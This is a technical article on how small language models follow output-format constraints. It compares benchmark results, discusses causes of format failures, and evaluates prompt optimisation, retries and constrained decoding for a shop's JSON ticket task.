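With reasoning on, the 9B Qwen model beats the 27B one without it. It comes within 3.5 points of Claude Opus 4.6 but remains 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Filters and other failures left some of the commercial models' answers empty, which slightly lowered their scores. Turning reasoning on for both Qwen models widened the gap between them from 6 points to almost 10, so reasoning doesn't make up for a model's smaller size if the larger model can use it too.

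Reasoning also makes responses slower. Average answers from the Qwen models grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100, including the reasoning, so a user on the same hardware would wait roughly eight times as long. That may be acceptable for a report that runs overnight, but not for a customer waiting in a chat window.

Reasoning doesn't help every small model. Apertus 1.5 8B rose from 35.3 to 44.3 on IFBench with reasoning turned on, close to the score of Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning off. But OLMo 3 7B Think, a version built to reason, scored 20.0, 8 points below the ordinary OLMo 3 7B. Trying both modes on the actual task would show whether reasoning helps.

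### Format compared with other requirements

COMPLEXIF has a second set of tasks, in which judge models check requirements such as tone or persona. The small model looks much closer to the large ones on these tasks, as on InFoBench in 2024. Qwen3.5 9B met 88.5% of these requirements and Claude Opus 4.6 met 94.5%, a difference of 6 points. On the format constraints, they met 27.3% and 43.9%, a difference of almost 17 points.

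Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of requirements met to requirements failed was 2.2 times that of Qwen3.5 9B on the judged requirements and 2.1 times on the format constraints. Compared with Claude, then, Qwen is no worse at format than at other requirements, and the format tasks are harder for both models. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen is much worse at format. Gemini's ratio was 1.7 times Qwen's on the judged requirements but 4.3 times on the format constraints. Some of that difference must come from running Qwen without reasoning.

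A small model can also score near 90% overall and still miss at least one requirement in many tasks. The judged tasks had about seven requirements each, and Qwen3.5 9B met all of them in only 57% of tasks, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Which constraints separate small models from large ones

The gap also depends on the kind of constraint. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, adapted IFEval to 30 languages and reported scores for each constraint type. The table shows how the percentage of correct answers changes from the small to the large model in three families, all of them from 2024:

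| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B to 72B | Gemma 2 9B to 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 45 to 92 | 67 to 88 | 69 to 88 |
| Whole answer in quotation marks | 29 to 83 | 56 to 84 | 64 to 79 |
| JSON output | 17 to 74 | 63 to 71 | 51 to 68 |
| Number of paragraphs | 30 to 89 | 46 to 76 | 61 to 64 |
| Number of bullet points | 34 to 81 | 53 to 70 | 67 to 69 |
| How often a keyword appears | 47 to 82 | 54 to 75 | 59 to 68 |
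| Number of words | 69 to 75 | 60 to 73 | 53 to 55 |
| How often a letter appears | 59 to 62 | 50 to 54 | 51 to 54 |

Small Llama models trail large ones by 47 and 54 points on commas and quotation marks, while the gaps in the other two families are 15 to 28 points. Zeng and colleagues describe the gaps as 40 to 60 points, which is true only of Llama. The larger Gemma model is only three times the size of the smaller one, which probably helps explain its modest lead.

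Averaged over all constraints, Llama 3.3 70B led the 8B model by 19 points in English but by 36 points across the 30 languages, so a user who works only in English would probably see smaller differences than those in the table.

JSON accuracy varies the most between model families. Llama 3.1 8B produced correct JSON in 17% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 63%, although they are about the same size. Someone who needed JSON in 2024 would have gained far more by switching from the small Llama to the small Qwen than by moving up to the larger Qwen, which scored only 8 points higher than the small one.

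A small gap can mean that both small and large models do poorly, as they did on word counts and letter counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study overall, met 60% of the word-count constraints, fewer than Llama 3.1 8B did. Someone whose only problem was length would have gained little by paying for a larger model of that generation.

Some constraints are still too hard for nearly every model in 2026. COMPLEXIF includes a request for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. The open models and the three Claude models failed all 369 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31. Across the 14 models in that study, the average pass rate was about 20% for IFBench's sentence constraints and 53% for its format constraints.

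Size doesn't reliably predict success even on the easier group. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B met only about 32% of those format constraints, while Gemini 3.1 Pro met 73%. A recent model of 8 or 9 billion parameters is therefore a reasonable first candidate for the shop's ticket, which needs JSON and a maximum length. The shop should run its 200 test emails through that model before paying for hardware that can hold a larger one.

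## Why small models break formats more often

A model may break a format because several constraints interfere with each other, because habits from its training override the instruction, because it can't count words or plan ahead, or because its own reasoning makes it follow the instruction less closely. Large models break formats too, so a cause can explain why small models do so more often only if it affects small models more strongly.

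### Several constraints at once

As noted earlier, Llama 3 8B met three VFF constraints at once less often than independent failures would predict, which suggests that combining constraints causes extra failures. The table makes the same comparison for more of Wang and colleagues' scores. The predicted score, or baseline, is the cube of the single-constraint score:

| Model | One constraint | Three, predicted | Three, measured | Shortfall |
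|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.4% | 22.0% | 15.8% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 28.3% | 23.6% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 29% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.6% | 17.2% | 11.9% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training on VFF | 85.6% | 62.6% | 38.4% | 39% |

Each score comes from about 7,000 prompts, so chance can't explain the shortfalls. The small Llama 3 model falls further below its baseline than the large one, which could mean that constraints interfere more in a small model. But the two Llama 2 models have almost the same shortfall, although one is ten times the size of the other. The trained version of Llama 3 8B, which was by far the best at single constraints, has the largest shortfall.

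But much of the shortfall probably comes from VFF's prompts rather than the models. VFF combines constraints at random, and these sometimes conflict, so even a perfect model would lose points. There was no shortfall on COMPLEXIF, where a strong model had already solved every task.

But impossible prompts would lower every model's score by the same proportion, and the shortfalls in the table range from 17% to 39%. Perhaps many combinations of constraints are hard but possible to satisfy, and models differ in how often they succeed.

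In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Mariya Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts containing 1 to 12 constraints from 36 types. To avoid conflicts between constraints, a program first discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy, including about 98% of those with 12 constraints. Code then scored the models' answers. On average, the models met about 72% of constraints that appeared alone, and this rate fell by about 8% of its value with each added constraint. With eight constraints, they met 41% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of the answers.

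This decline seems to come from the number of constraints rather than from particular pairs that clash. If two constraints clashed, answers that met one would tend to break the other. Vasileva calculated the correlations for 601 pairs and found only one negative correlation worth noting, and it was weak. The strongest positive correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

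Success rates fell much more for some types of constraint than for others. Including a required word takes a single decision, and the models managed it 98% of the time when it was the only constraint and 80% of the time across all prompts. Writing a set number of paragraphs requires keeping track throughout the answer, and the models managed that 100% of the time when it was the only constraint but only 40% of the time across all prompts.

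Refusals and output limits account for part of the decline. Among the prompts that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed even though the constraints could be satisfied, about half were refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro handled more constraints when it had a higher output limit. The experiment doesn't establish whether small models decline faster, because the smallest model of known size was Llama 3.1 70B. It satisfied all the constraints in 11.6% of the prompts, close to the 405B version's 12.4%.

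Goldstein and colleagues provide better evidence about size. Most tasks in LIFT-Bench come with an outline and attach constraints to individual sections of a document. The researchers could therefore compare sections that had the same number of constraints while the number in the rest of the document rose through four levels. The table shows how much a section's score changed with each step up:

| Model | Change per step |
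|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | −4.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5% |

Constraints elsewhere in the document hardly affect the strongest models but clearly lower the scores of the smaller ones. This is the most direct evidence that a heavier load hurts smaller models more. It applies only indirectly to 7B models, because the smallest open model tested has about 20 billion parameters, and its scores fell less than those of the larger Qwen3-32B.

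Percentages also make strong models look more robust than they are. On long documents, GPT-5.5's overall score fell from 98% at the lowest level to 91% at the highest, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 67% to 47%. The nano model lost more points, but the share of points that GPT-5.5 missed more than quadrupled, from 2% to 9%, while the nano model's rose from 33% to 53%. (These totals include the effect of extra constraints within each section.)

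### Habits from training

Training texts contain many multiple-choice questions with correct answers and very few with deliberately wrong ones. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested whether models can break such a pattern when instructed to. They gave five Qwen3.5 models the same questions under a normal instruction and a conflicting one, which was to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a maths problem.

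To separate ignoring an instruction from being unable to do the task, they considered only the questions that a model answered correctly under the normal instruction. The instruction-following failure rate is the share of those questions for which the model still gave the original right answer under the conflicting instruction. These are averages over three wordings:

| Model | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of informal texts | Sentiment of film reviews | Arithmetic |
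|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 95.7% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 98.0% | 89.8% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 80.7% | 29.5% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.1% | 20.0% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.2% | 2.7% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

In the reading and sentiment tasks, the two smallest models nearly always gave the usual answer, while the 27B model rarely did. The arithmetic results are less regular, and those for the two smallest models come from very few questions because these models solved fewer than 10% of the 180 problems.

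At 9 billion parameters, the model's failure rate depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. On a set of sentences from financial news, it averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A spread that wide means the model followed one wording almost perfectly and mostly failed to follow another.

The experiment concerns the content of answers, not their format. In the reading and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a model couldn't break the output format. They also turned reasoning off, so a model had to work out the right answer and change it before producing its first token. Small models may struggle because they lack the capacity to do both at once, rather than because of a strong habit. The researchers caution that their measures show when models fail but not why.

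Habit is still a plausible explanation for some format errors. When a model is told to return only a JSON object but puts it in a code fence, it may be repeating what was right in most of its training examples, since a fence makes code easier to read in a chat window. If so, two models of the same size could have different habits because their developers trained them differently. That would fit the 2024 JSON results, in which Qwen2.5-7B succeeded almost four times as often as Llama 3.1 8B. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that habit caused the gap.

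### Counting words and planning ahead

Models also struggle with length limits because they generate tokens, which don't match words one to one, and can't go back to shorten a sentence. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *LARFT* that models follow length instructions poorly because they lack an internal sense of length. The researchers tried to give models this sense through two kinds of training.

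In the first, a model writes answers of a requested length and receives a higher reward the closer it gets. If L is the actual number of words and c the requested number, the reward is:

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

A 90-word answer to a request for 100 words scores 0.9. In the second kind of training, the model receives one of its own answers and a request to count the words, and learns to reply with the right number.

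The researchers then tested whether practice at counting is enough to make models follow length instructions. They trained four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters on the counting task alone and tested them on a benchmark called LIFEBench. The scores hardly changed. Llama 3.2 3B went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. Learning to recognise a length evidently didn't teach the models to produce one. The researchers call this a "cognition-action gap".

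Models that learned to count before training with the length reward scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone. Doing both kinds of training together worked best, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 53.8 to 80.6 and Llama 3.1 8B from 43.9 to 77.5. Models of this size can therefore learn to control length much better than they usually do.

Zhang and colleagues could also estimate the length of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from its internal activations. The activations at an answer's last token were enough, even in the second layer. From about the tenth layer, they could also estimate the final length from the activations at the first token, before the model had written the rest. They interpret this as planning. However, the prompt states the requested length, so the activations at the first token may partly reflect the request. Even if the activations do contain information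 about the final length, the model may not use it to decide when to stop.

Large models also control length poorly. In the tests described in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), Llama 3 8B broke the length limit in 7.0% of its answers, Llama 3 70B in 10.2% and GPT-4 Turbo in 49.3%. The small model probably did best because its answers were shorter anyway, averaging 145 words compared with 187 for GPT-4 Turbo. A model that tends to write briefly can keep the shop's summaries under 20 words even if it can't count words.

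### Reasoning before answering

Two studies from May 2025 found that letting a model reason before it answers often increased format errors. If poor planning caused these errors, reasoning should have reduced them.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to reason step by step before answering IFEval's prompts. The share of instructions followed fell for 13 of them. It dropped from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama 3 8B, from 63.6% to 57.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 85.6% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 70B.

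In the cases where reasoning changed the result, the researchers found that it helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting the whole answer in quotation marks, and with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter "q" six times. It did harm when a model focused on the content and missed a simple constraint, such as a word limit or a ban on capitals, or when it added something helpful but forbidden, such as a translation in an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language. With reasoning on, the shop's model might therefore return valid JSON more often but write summaries that are too long.

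To explain the failures, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it generates the next one. The models usually gave the constraints less attention while writing their answers if they had reasoned first. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the drop was larger on average in cases where reasoning did harm. Some drop is unavoidable because the weights add up to one and the reasoning takes a share of them. The larger drop in failed cases is more informative, but it's only a correlation, since the researchers didn't test whether increasing attention to the constraints prevents the failures.

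In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three format constraints to maths problems. When a 1.5B model was about to stop reasoning, they inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. The longer it reasoned this way, the fewer constraints it met. For Qwen3-32B, repeating the constraints just before the final answer raised the share of fully compliant answers from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered the share of problems solved from 70.0% to 63.8%.

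These results suggest that a constraint has less influence when more text separates it from the answer. Repeating the constraints improved compliance much less in the only 7B model tested this way. The share of individual constraints it met rose from 32.3% to 33.1%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and compliance. The difference may come from the tasks, since Fu and colleagues used maths problems that can require thousands of tokens of reasoning, while IFEval's prompts need little.

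Newer results are more favorable to reasoning. It greatly improved Qwen3.5 9B's score on COMPLEXIF, though it doesn't help every small model. Reasoning may have harmed the small models that Li and colleagues tested because most of them had no special training in it. Just asking for a plan doesn't seem to help, even in strong models. When Vasileva told three strong models to plan before answering, they could handle no more constraints than they did with a control prompt that allowed the same number of tokens.

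Reasoning doesn't explain the gap between small and large models. In the IFEval experiment, it lowered the scores of Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters by almost the same amount, between 8 and 9 points each. Small models also trail large ones when reasoning is off.

### Post-training without more parameters

Several groups have greatly improved small models' formatting through further training, without adding parameters, which suggests that seven or eight billion parameters are enough for reliable formatting. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on VFF, raising its score on three constraints from less than half of GPT-4-turbo's to slightly above it. Wen and colleagues, the developers of *ScopeIF*, report that their training lets the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models rival or surpass Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, two much stronger general models, on precise constraints.

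Goldstein and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on LIFT-Bench even more, from 42.3% to 82.2%, by training it on tasks of the same kind. Claude Fable 5, a leading commercial model of 2026, averages 83.2% on the same ten parts of the benchmark. The 7B model therefore had enough parameters to learn these formats, and its low score before training was mostly due to a lack of training on them.

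However, the trained model gained only 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.8 on IFBench. Llama 3 8B's prompt-level score on IFEval rose by only 0.3 points after training on VFF. Both models mostly learned the kinds of task they were trained on. Training can also improve small models on unfamiliar constraints, as it did for the STAIF version of Tülu 3 8B on IFBench, but success on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that improvement.

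Larger models also improve with training, so equal training might not close the gap. With training, Qwen3-32B rose from 67% to 91% on LIFT-Bench. Its lead over the 7B model shrank from 25 points to 9, but its ratio of points won to points missed only fell from 2.8 times the 7B model's to 2.3 times. The two models come from different generations, so this lead may not be due to size alone.

### Which causes have experimental support

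The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed one factor and measured the effect. They show that adding constraints reduces compliance with the others, that counting practice alone doesn't improve length control, that longer reasoning can make a model break constraints, and that training can greatly improve a small model's formatting. Only the effect of adding constraints appears to be stronger in smaller models, and the evidence for that comes from models with more than nine billion parameters.

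Chat habits and reduced attention remain conjectural explanations, at least for format errors. Another conjecture is that large models learn unfamiliar formats from general training, while small ones need specific practice. This would explain why small models score low at first and improve so much with training. Testing it would require giving small and large models of the same generation identical training, then comparing them on formats that neither had practised.

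The shop can look for the cause of its failures by testing one constraint at a time. If the model keeps summaries under 20 words when that is the only requirement but not when it also has to write JSON, the combination is the problem, and asking for the summary in a separate step may help. If the summaries are too long even when length is the only requirement, rewording the limit is the better first step.

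## Getting a valid format at run time: prompts, retries and constrained decoding

Someone who runs a small model can make its output format more reliable without changing its parameters. The easiest way is to improve the prompt. Software can also discard answers that fail the checker and ask the model again, or block invalid tokens while the model writes.

### Improving the prompt

*When Correct Isn't Usable* tests prompts on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. An answer counts only if the solution is right and the output is a JSON object with the fields `reasoning` and `answer`. The table compares a short handwritten prompt that asks for this object with prompts revised by a program. The scores for the revised prompts are averages of five runs.

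| Model | Short prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 85.8% |

The paper also reports 0% for all three models in a "naive" condition, but the prompt there never mentions JSON. The result only shows that these models don't return JSON unless asked.

Gemma solved 88.4% of the problems with the short prompt but scored 0% because it put every JSON object in a code fence. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, made the same mistake on every problem. Revising the prompt once to ban markdown and code blocks raised Gemma's score on a validation set from 0% to about 80%. Software that removed the fence before parsing would have done about as well as the final prompt, since most of the answers inside were already right.

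The optimiser, AloLab, runs the small model on 150 problems and checks its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for patterns in the failures and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the prompt that scored best on 100 other problems.

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the short prompt led Llama to write its answers in LaTeX, a notation full of backslashes. A backslash has a special meaning inside a JSON string, so only 47.4% of the outputs were valid JSON. The optimiser added an instruction to write fractions as "3/4" and roots as "sqrt(5)", which raised that share to 77.9%. A person could have found this fault and Gemma's by reading a few failed answers.

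The researchers work for Alomana, which built AloLab, and they deliberately kept the handwritten prompt minimal. They didn't test a prompt that a person had revised after seeing the model's mistakes. Their results therefore show that revising a prompt in response to real failures is worthwhile, but not that doing so requires an automatic optimiser.

Prompt optimisation can also fail. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the prompts, Llama averaged 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%. Even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote them, one of the five Qwen runs ended with a score no better than the short prompt's.

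### Retrying failed answers

If a model returns a valid answer with probability p, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one valid answer in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With an 80% chance of a valid format per attempt, two attempts would give 96% and three would give 99.2%. Retries would add few calls because the program repeats only the requests that failed. With a limit of three attempts, it would make 1.24 calls per email on average.

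But format failures tend to cluster on certain requests. Suppose the shop's model always succeeds on 75 of 100 emails, succeeds half the time on 10, and never succeeds on the other 15. Its success rate on the first attempt is still 80%, but three attempts raise it only to about 84%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 85%. Gemma put every answer in a fence, so retrying would not have fixed its output.

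Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 is almost pointless, so the program should raise the temperature for retries or change the prompt. The shop's checker returns a list of broken constraints, so the second prompt could include a message such as "summary has more than 20 words".

Dong and colleagues tested resampling on IFEval++, their benchmark of groups of ten closely related prompts. They generated several answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and used the checker to find one that complied. A group passed if all ten prompts had at least one compliant answer. With one answer per prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0%, and no other open model in the study scored above 63.4%. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both scored above 71.0%.

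The gains levelled off at around twelve answers per prompt, which suggests that the models fail some requests almost every time. The program therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as sending the email to a member of staff.

Retries can only correct faults that the checker detects. If the first answer has a valid format but gives an urgent ticket low priority, the program accepts it without retrying. Retries also give a faulty checker more chances to accept a bad answer. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, and the model fails on the same email three times, the chance that one of those answers gets through is about 14%.

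### How constrained decoding blocks invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model writes. It needs a formal description of the permitted output, such as this JSON schema for the shop's ticket:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "summary": {"type": "string"},
    "priority": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]},
    "order_id": {"type": "integer"}
  },
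  "required": ["summary", "priority", "order_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

At each step, the model gives every token a probability as usual. The software then finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid ticket and sets the probability of all others to zero, which is called masking. The table shows some of the steps, assuming that the software requires the keys in the schema's order:

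| Text so far | What may come next | What the mask blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An opening brace | "Here is the ticket:" or a code fence |
| The opening brace | The key `summary` | Any other key |
| `"priority": "` | `low`, `medium` or `high` | `urgent` |
| `"order_id": ` | A digit or a minus sign | A quotation mark |
| The closing brace | The end of the answer | "Hope this helps!" |

After masking, the software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p(t) is the original probability of an allowed token t, and α is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is p(t) / α. Suppose the model has just written `"priority": "` and each of these words is one token:

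| Token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| `high` | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| `urgent` | 0.20 | 0 |
| `medium` | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| `low` | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Here α is 0.80, so the mask changes little. But at the first step, a model that would otherwise start with "Here is the ticket" might give the opening brace a probability of only 0.01. The mask would still force the model to write the brace and continue from that unlikely beginning.

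This mask prevents the code fence and quoted order number shown in the first section, but it can't correct the wrong priority, because `low` is a permitted value. The word limit is also difficult, because JSON Schema can limit a string's length in characters but has no setting for words. A regular expression (a pattern for matching text) could allow at most 20 words. But the mask doesn't help the model plan, so the model might close the string mid-sentence after the twentieth word.

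A mask can cause an error. If a customer gives no order number, this schema still requires an integer, so the mask forces the model to output a made-up one. The shop should allow `null` for such emails in both the schema and the instruction.

Masking also does not guarantee a complete answer. If the model reaches the output limit before the closing brace, the JSON is invalid. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) found that 98.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's masked answers to maths problems followed the schema. Cut-off answers probably account for at least some of the other 2.0%.

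### How Outlines and XGrammar compile a schema

A model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so comparing each of them with the whole schema at every step would be too slow. The software therefore compiles the schema, converting it into a form that is quick to look up.

Outlines, an open-source library, turns the schema into a regular expression and then turns that expression into a finite-state machine. Each state represents a position in the ticket, such as "inside the summary" or "after the colon of `order_id`", and determines which tokens may follow. When the model writes a token, the machine moves to the next state.

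XGrammar, another open-source library, compiles the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text. It then marks the allowed tokens in a bitmask, a row of ones and zeros with one digit per token in the vocabulary.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured how much time XGrammar and Outlines add on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by at most 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to compile a schema, and 19.5 seconds for the slowest one. It also slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of the five models. The shop uses the same schema for every email, so it would need to compile the schema only once.

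Other tests found much larger delays. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, requests took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constrained decoding as in the naive condition. Reddy and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B took more than ten times as long to answer 500 problems with XGrammar as without it. Their test processed many problems at once on a fast graphics card, so preparing the masks may have slowed generation. Differences in answer length may also have contributed. The shop should time constrained decoding on its own hardware, with its usual number of simultaneous requests.

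### Three studies with different results

Chavan's study and two others give very different impressions of what constrained decoding does to the content of an answer:

| Study | Models | Task | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan | Five models, 0.6B to 4B | 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt | 78.6% to 100% valid; content score 0.77 to 1.00 | 100% valid; content score 0.94 to 1.00 with XGrammar |
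| Ray | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 calendar requests | 100% valid; 91.5% right | 100% valid; 48.0% right |
| *When Correct Isn't Usable* | Three models, 7B to 9B | GSM8K | 0% to 74.3% valid and right with the short prompt | 15.3% to 52.5% valid and right |

Masking fixed every structural fault in Chavan's tests, and content scores rose for every model except Qwen3-4B, which already had a perfect score. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98". Masking forced them to write numbers, and their content scores rose from 0 to 1. The models had apparently read the prices correctly before masking, so part of the gain in content scores is a gain in format. The test also has only 14 tasks, so each one accounts for 7 percentage points of validity.

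Masking couldn't make up for a model's failure to understand the task. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email, but the schema accepted a list with only one. Qwen3-0.6B left out the email with or without masking. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, although the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found a large loss of accuracy that a validity check couldn't detect. The model had to turn a request into a calendar entry with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Under a hard schema (one enforced by masking), it made 104 errors in 200 entries, and in 102 of them only the duration was wrong. For example, it booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes, an entry that a calendar program would accept.

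Ray's main experiment shows a similar shift. Three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 short questions each. Masking with a schema that had only an answer field raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of answers that were right, valid or not, fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that was both valid and right barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. The main effect was to replace failures that a format check would catch with valid but wrong answers, which rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

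In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, masking did worse than the optimised prompt for all three models but better than the short prompt for two of them. Only Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell, from 74.3% to 32.8%.

### Why the studies disagree

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), they found that strict formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%, partly because a model may have to fill in the answer field before it has worked out the answer. Later researchers have disagreed about whether the masking itself causes the drop.

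Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a mathematical argument that it doesn't. If a model would write a valid answer y with probability p(y), masking changes this to:

q(y) = p(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₜ)

Each α is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No α can exceed 1, so every valid answer becomes at least as probable as before. If the prompt stays the same and the mask allows every acceptable answer, masking can't reduce the share of answers that are both valid and correct.

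This makes Ray's calendar result puzzling. All 200 answers were already valid without masking, so a mask that allowed every valid entry should have left the score close to 91.5%. The software may have accepted only some valid forms, such as one order of the fields, or it may have had a bug. The prompts may also have differed. The template in Ray's appendix doesn't name the required fields, so it's unclear what instructions each run received. Ray also found that one model's accuracy depended on which of two serving programs ran it, and one of those programs needed a patch to work at all. Whatever the cause, a shop with the same software would still get the wrong durations.

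In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, the constrained runs left the format instructions out of the prompt, on the assumption that the grammar made them unnecessary, so the models had to write JSON without being asked to. With Gemma, 52.4% of the outputs were exact duplicates, a sign that something had gone badly wrong. These results are a good reason to keep the format instructions in the prompt when masking is on, but they aren't a fair test of masking, because the prompts differed too.

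Researchers also score answers differently, which can change whether masking appears to help. Reddy and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 difficult maths problems. When correct answers counted in any format, the model scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% with a prompt that described the JSON format, and 43.6% when masking was added to the JSON prompt. They attribute the drop to masking. But when only valid JSON counted, as in their main results, the model scored 40.4% with the JSON prompt alone and 43.6% with masking. Without masking, the model apparently often solved the problem in ordinary text instead of JSON. Masking forced it to put its working inside the JSON object, where it solved fewer problems.

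*The Format Tax* (2026) also counted correct answers even when the format was invalid, but found only a small loss from masking. Accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a structured format, and 55.7% with masking, so most of the loss came from asking for the format. The small loss from masking conflicts with the 28-point drop Reddy and colleagues found, though different models and tasks may explain part of the difference.

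The task and the schema matter too. Most of Chavan's tasks involve finding or arranging information, so a model needs little room to reason, but maths needs more. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an answer field. Under masking it returned 27, the value of the intermediate step 2x − 1, instead of 14, the value of x.

Stricter data types can also reduce accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field from text to an integer, Qwen2.5-3B's masked score on GSM8K fell from 81.6% to 63.0%. The 81.6% may be a mistake, since their main results give 73.2% for the same model. With that figure, the drop would be about 10 points instead of 19.

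The effect of a formatting technique may also depend on how strong the model is. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the same technique can have no effect on strong models and severely harm weaker ones. The largest losses in Ray's study come from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so a 7B model might lose less.

### Reasoning first and packaging afterwards

Several remedies let the model work out its answer before it has to follow the format. The simplest is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. In a small test on four models, Ray found that 26.8% of answers were both valid and correct with an answer field alone, and 36.5% with a reasoning field before it. The figure was 40.7% when the model reasoned in free text and the answer was formatted afterwards, the approach Ray recommends.

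Reddy and colleagues' draft-conditioned constrained decoding does this in two steps. The model first writes a draft in any format. It then receives the question and its draft, and writes the final answer with masking on. By then the reasoning is finished and the model is more likely to write the JSON object, so the mask has to change the probabilities less. For Qwen2.5-7B, the allowed tokens' average share of the probability on one test rose from 0.80 to 0.92.

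| Model and task | Masking alone | Draft first, then masking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, difficult maths | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difficult maths | 28.6% | 35.0% |

When Qwen2.5-7B copied its draft answers into JSON on the difficult problems, it kept the right answer from only 75.7% of its correct drafts, which is a serious weakness, and corrected only 1.3% of the wrong ones. Short drafts help less. Llama scored 29.2% with drafts of up to 256 tokens, hardly better than with masking alone, and 34.8% with drafts of up to 1,024. In a timed test of Qwen2.5-7B, the extra step added 13% to the time that masking alone took.

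*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines the two steps into one answer. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger, such as an opening brace, which switches the mask on. The method added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but a brace in the reasoning can switch the mask on too early.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested masks that use knowledge about the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so the mask allowed only four-letter answers. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted each answer from a small model's free reasoning. With the same prompts and reasoning, adding the mask raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.6% for Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning and from 72.1% to 73.5% for Qwen3-8B's. The gains were small, but all six models they tested this way improved.

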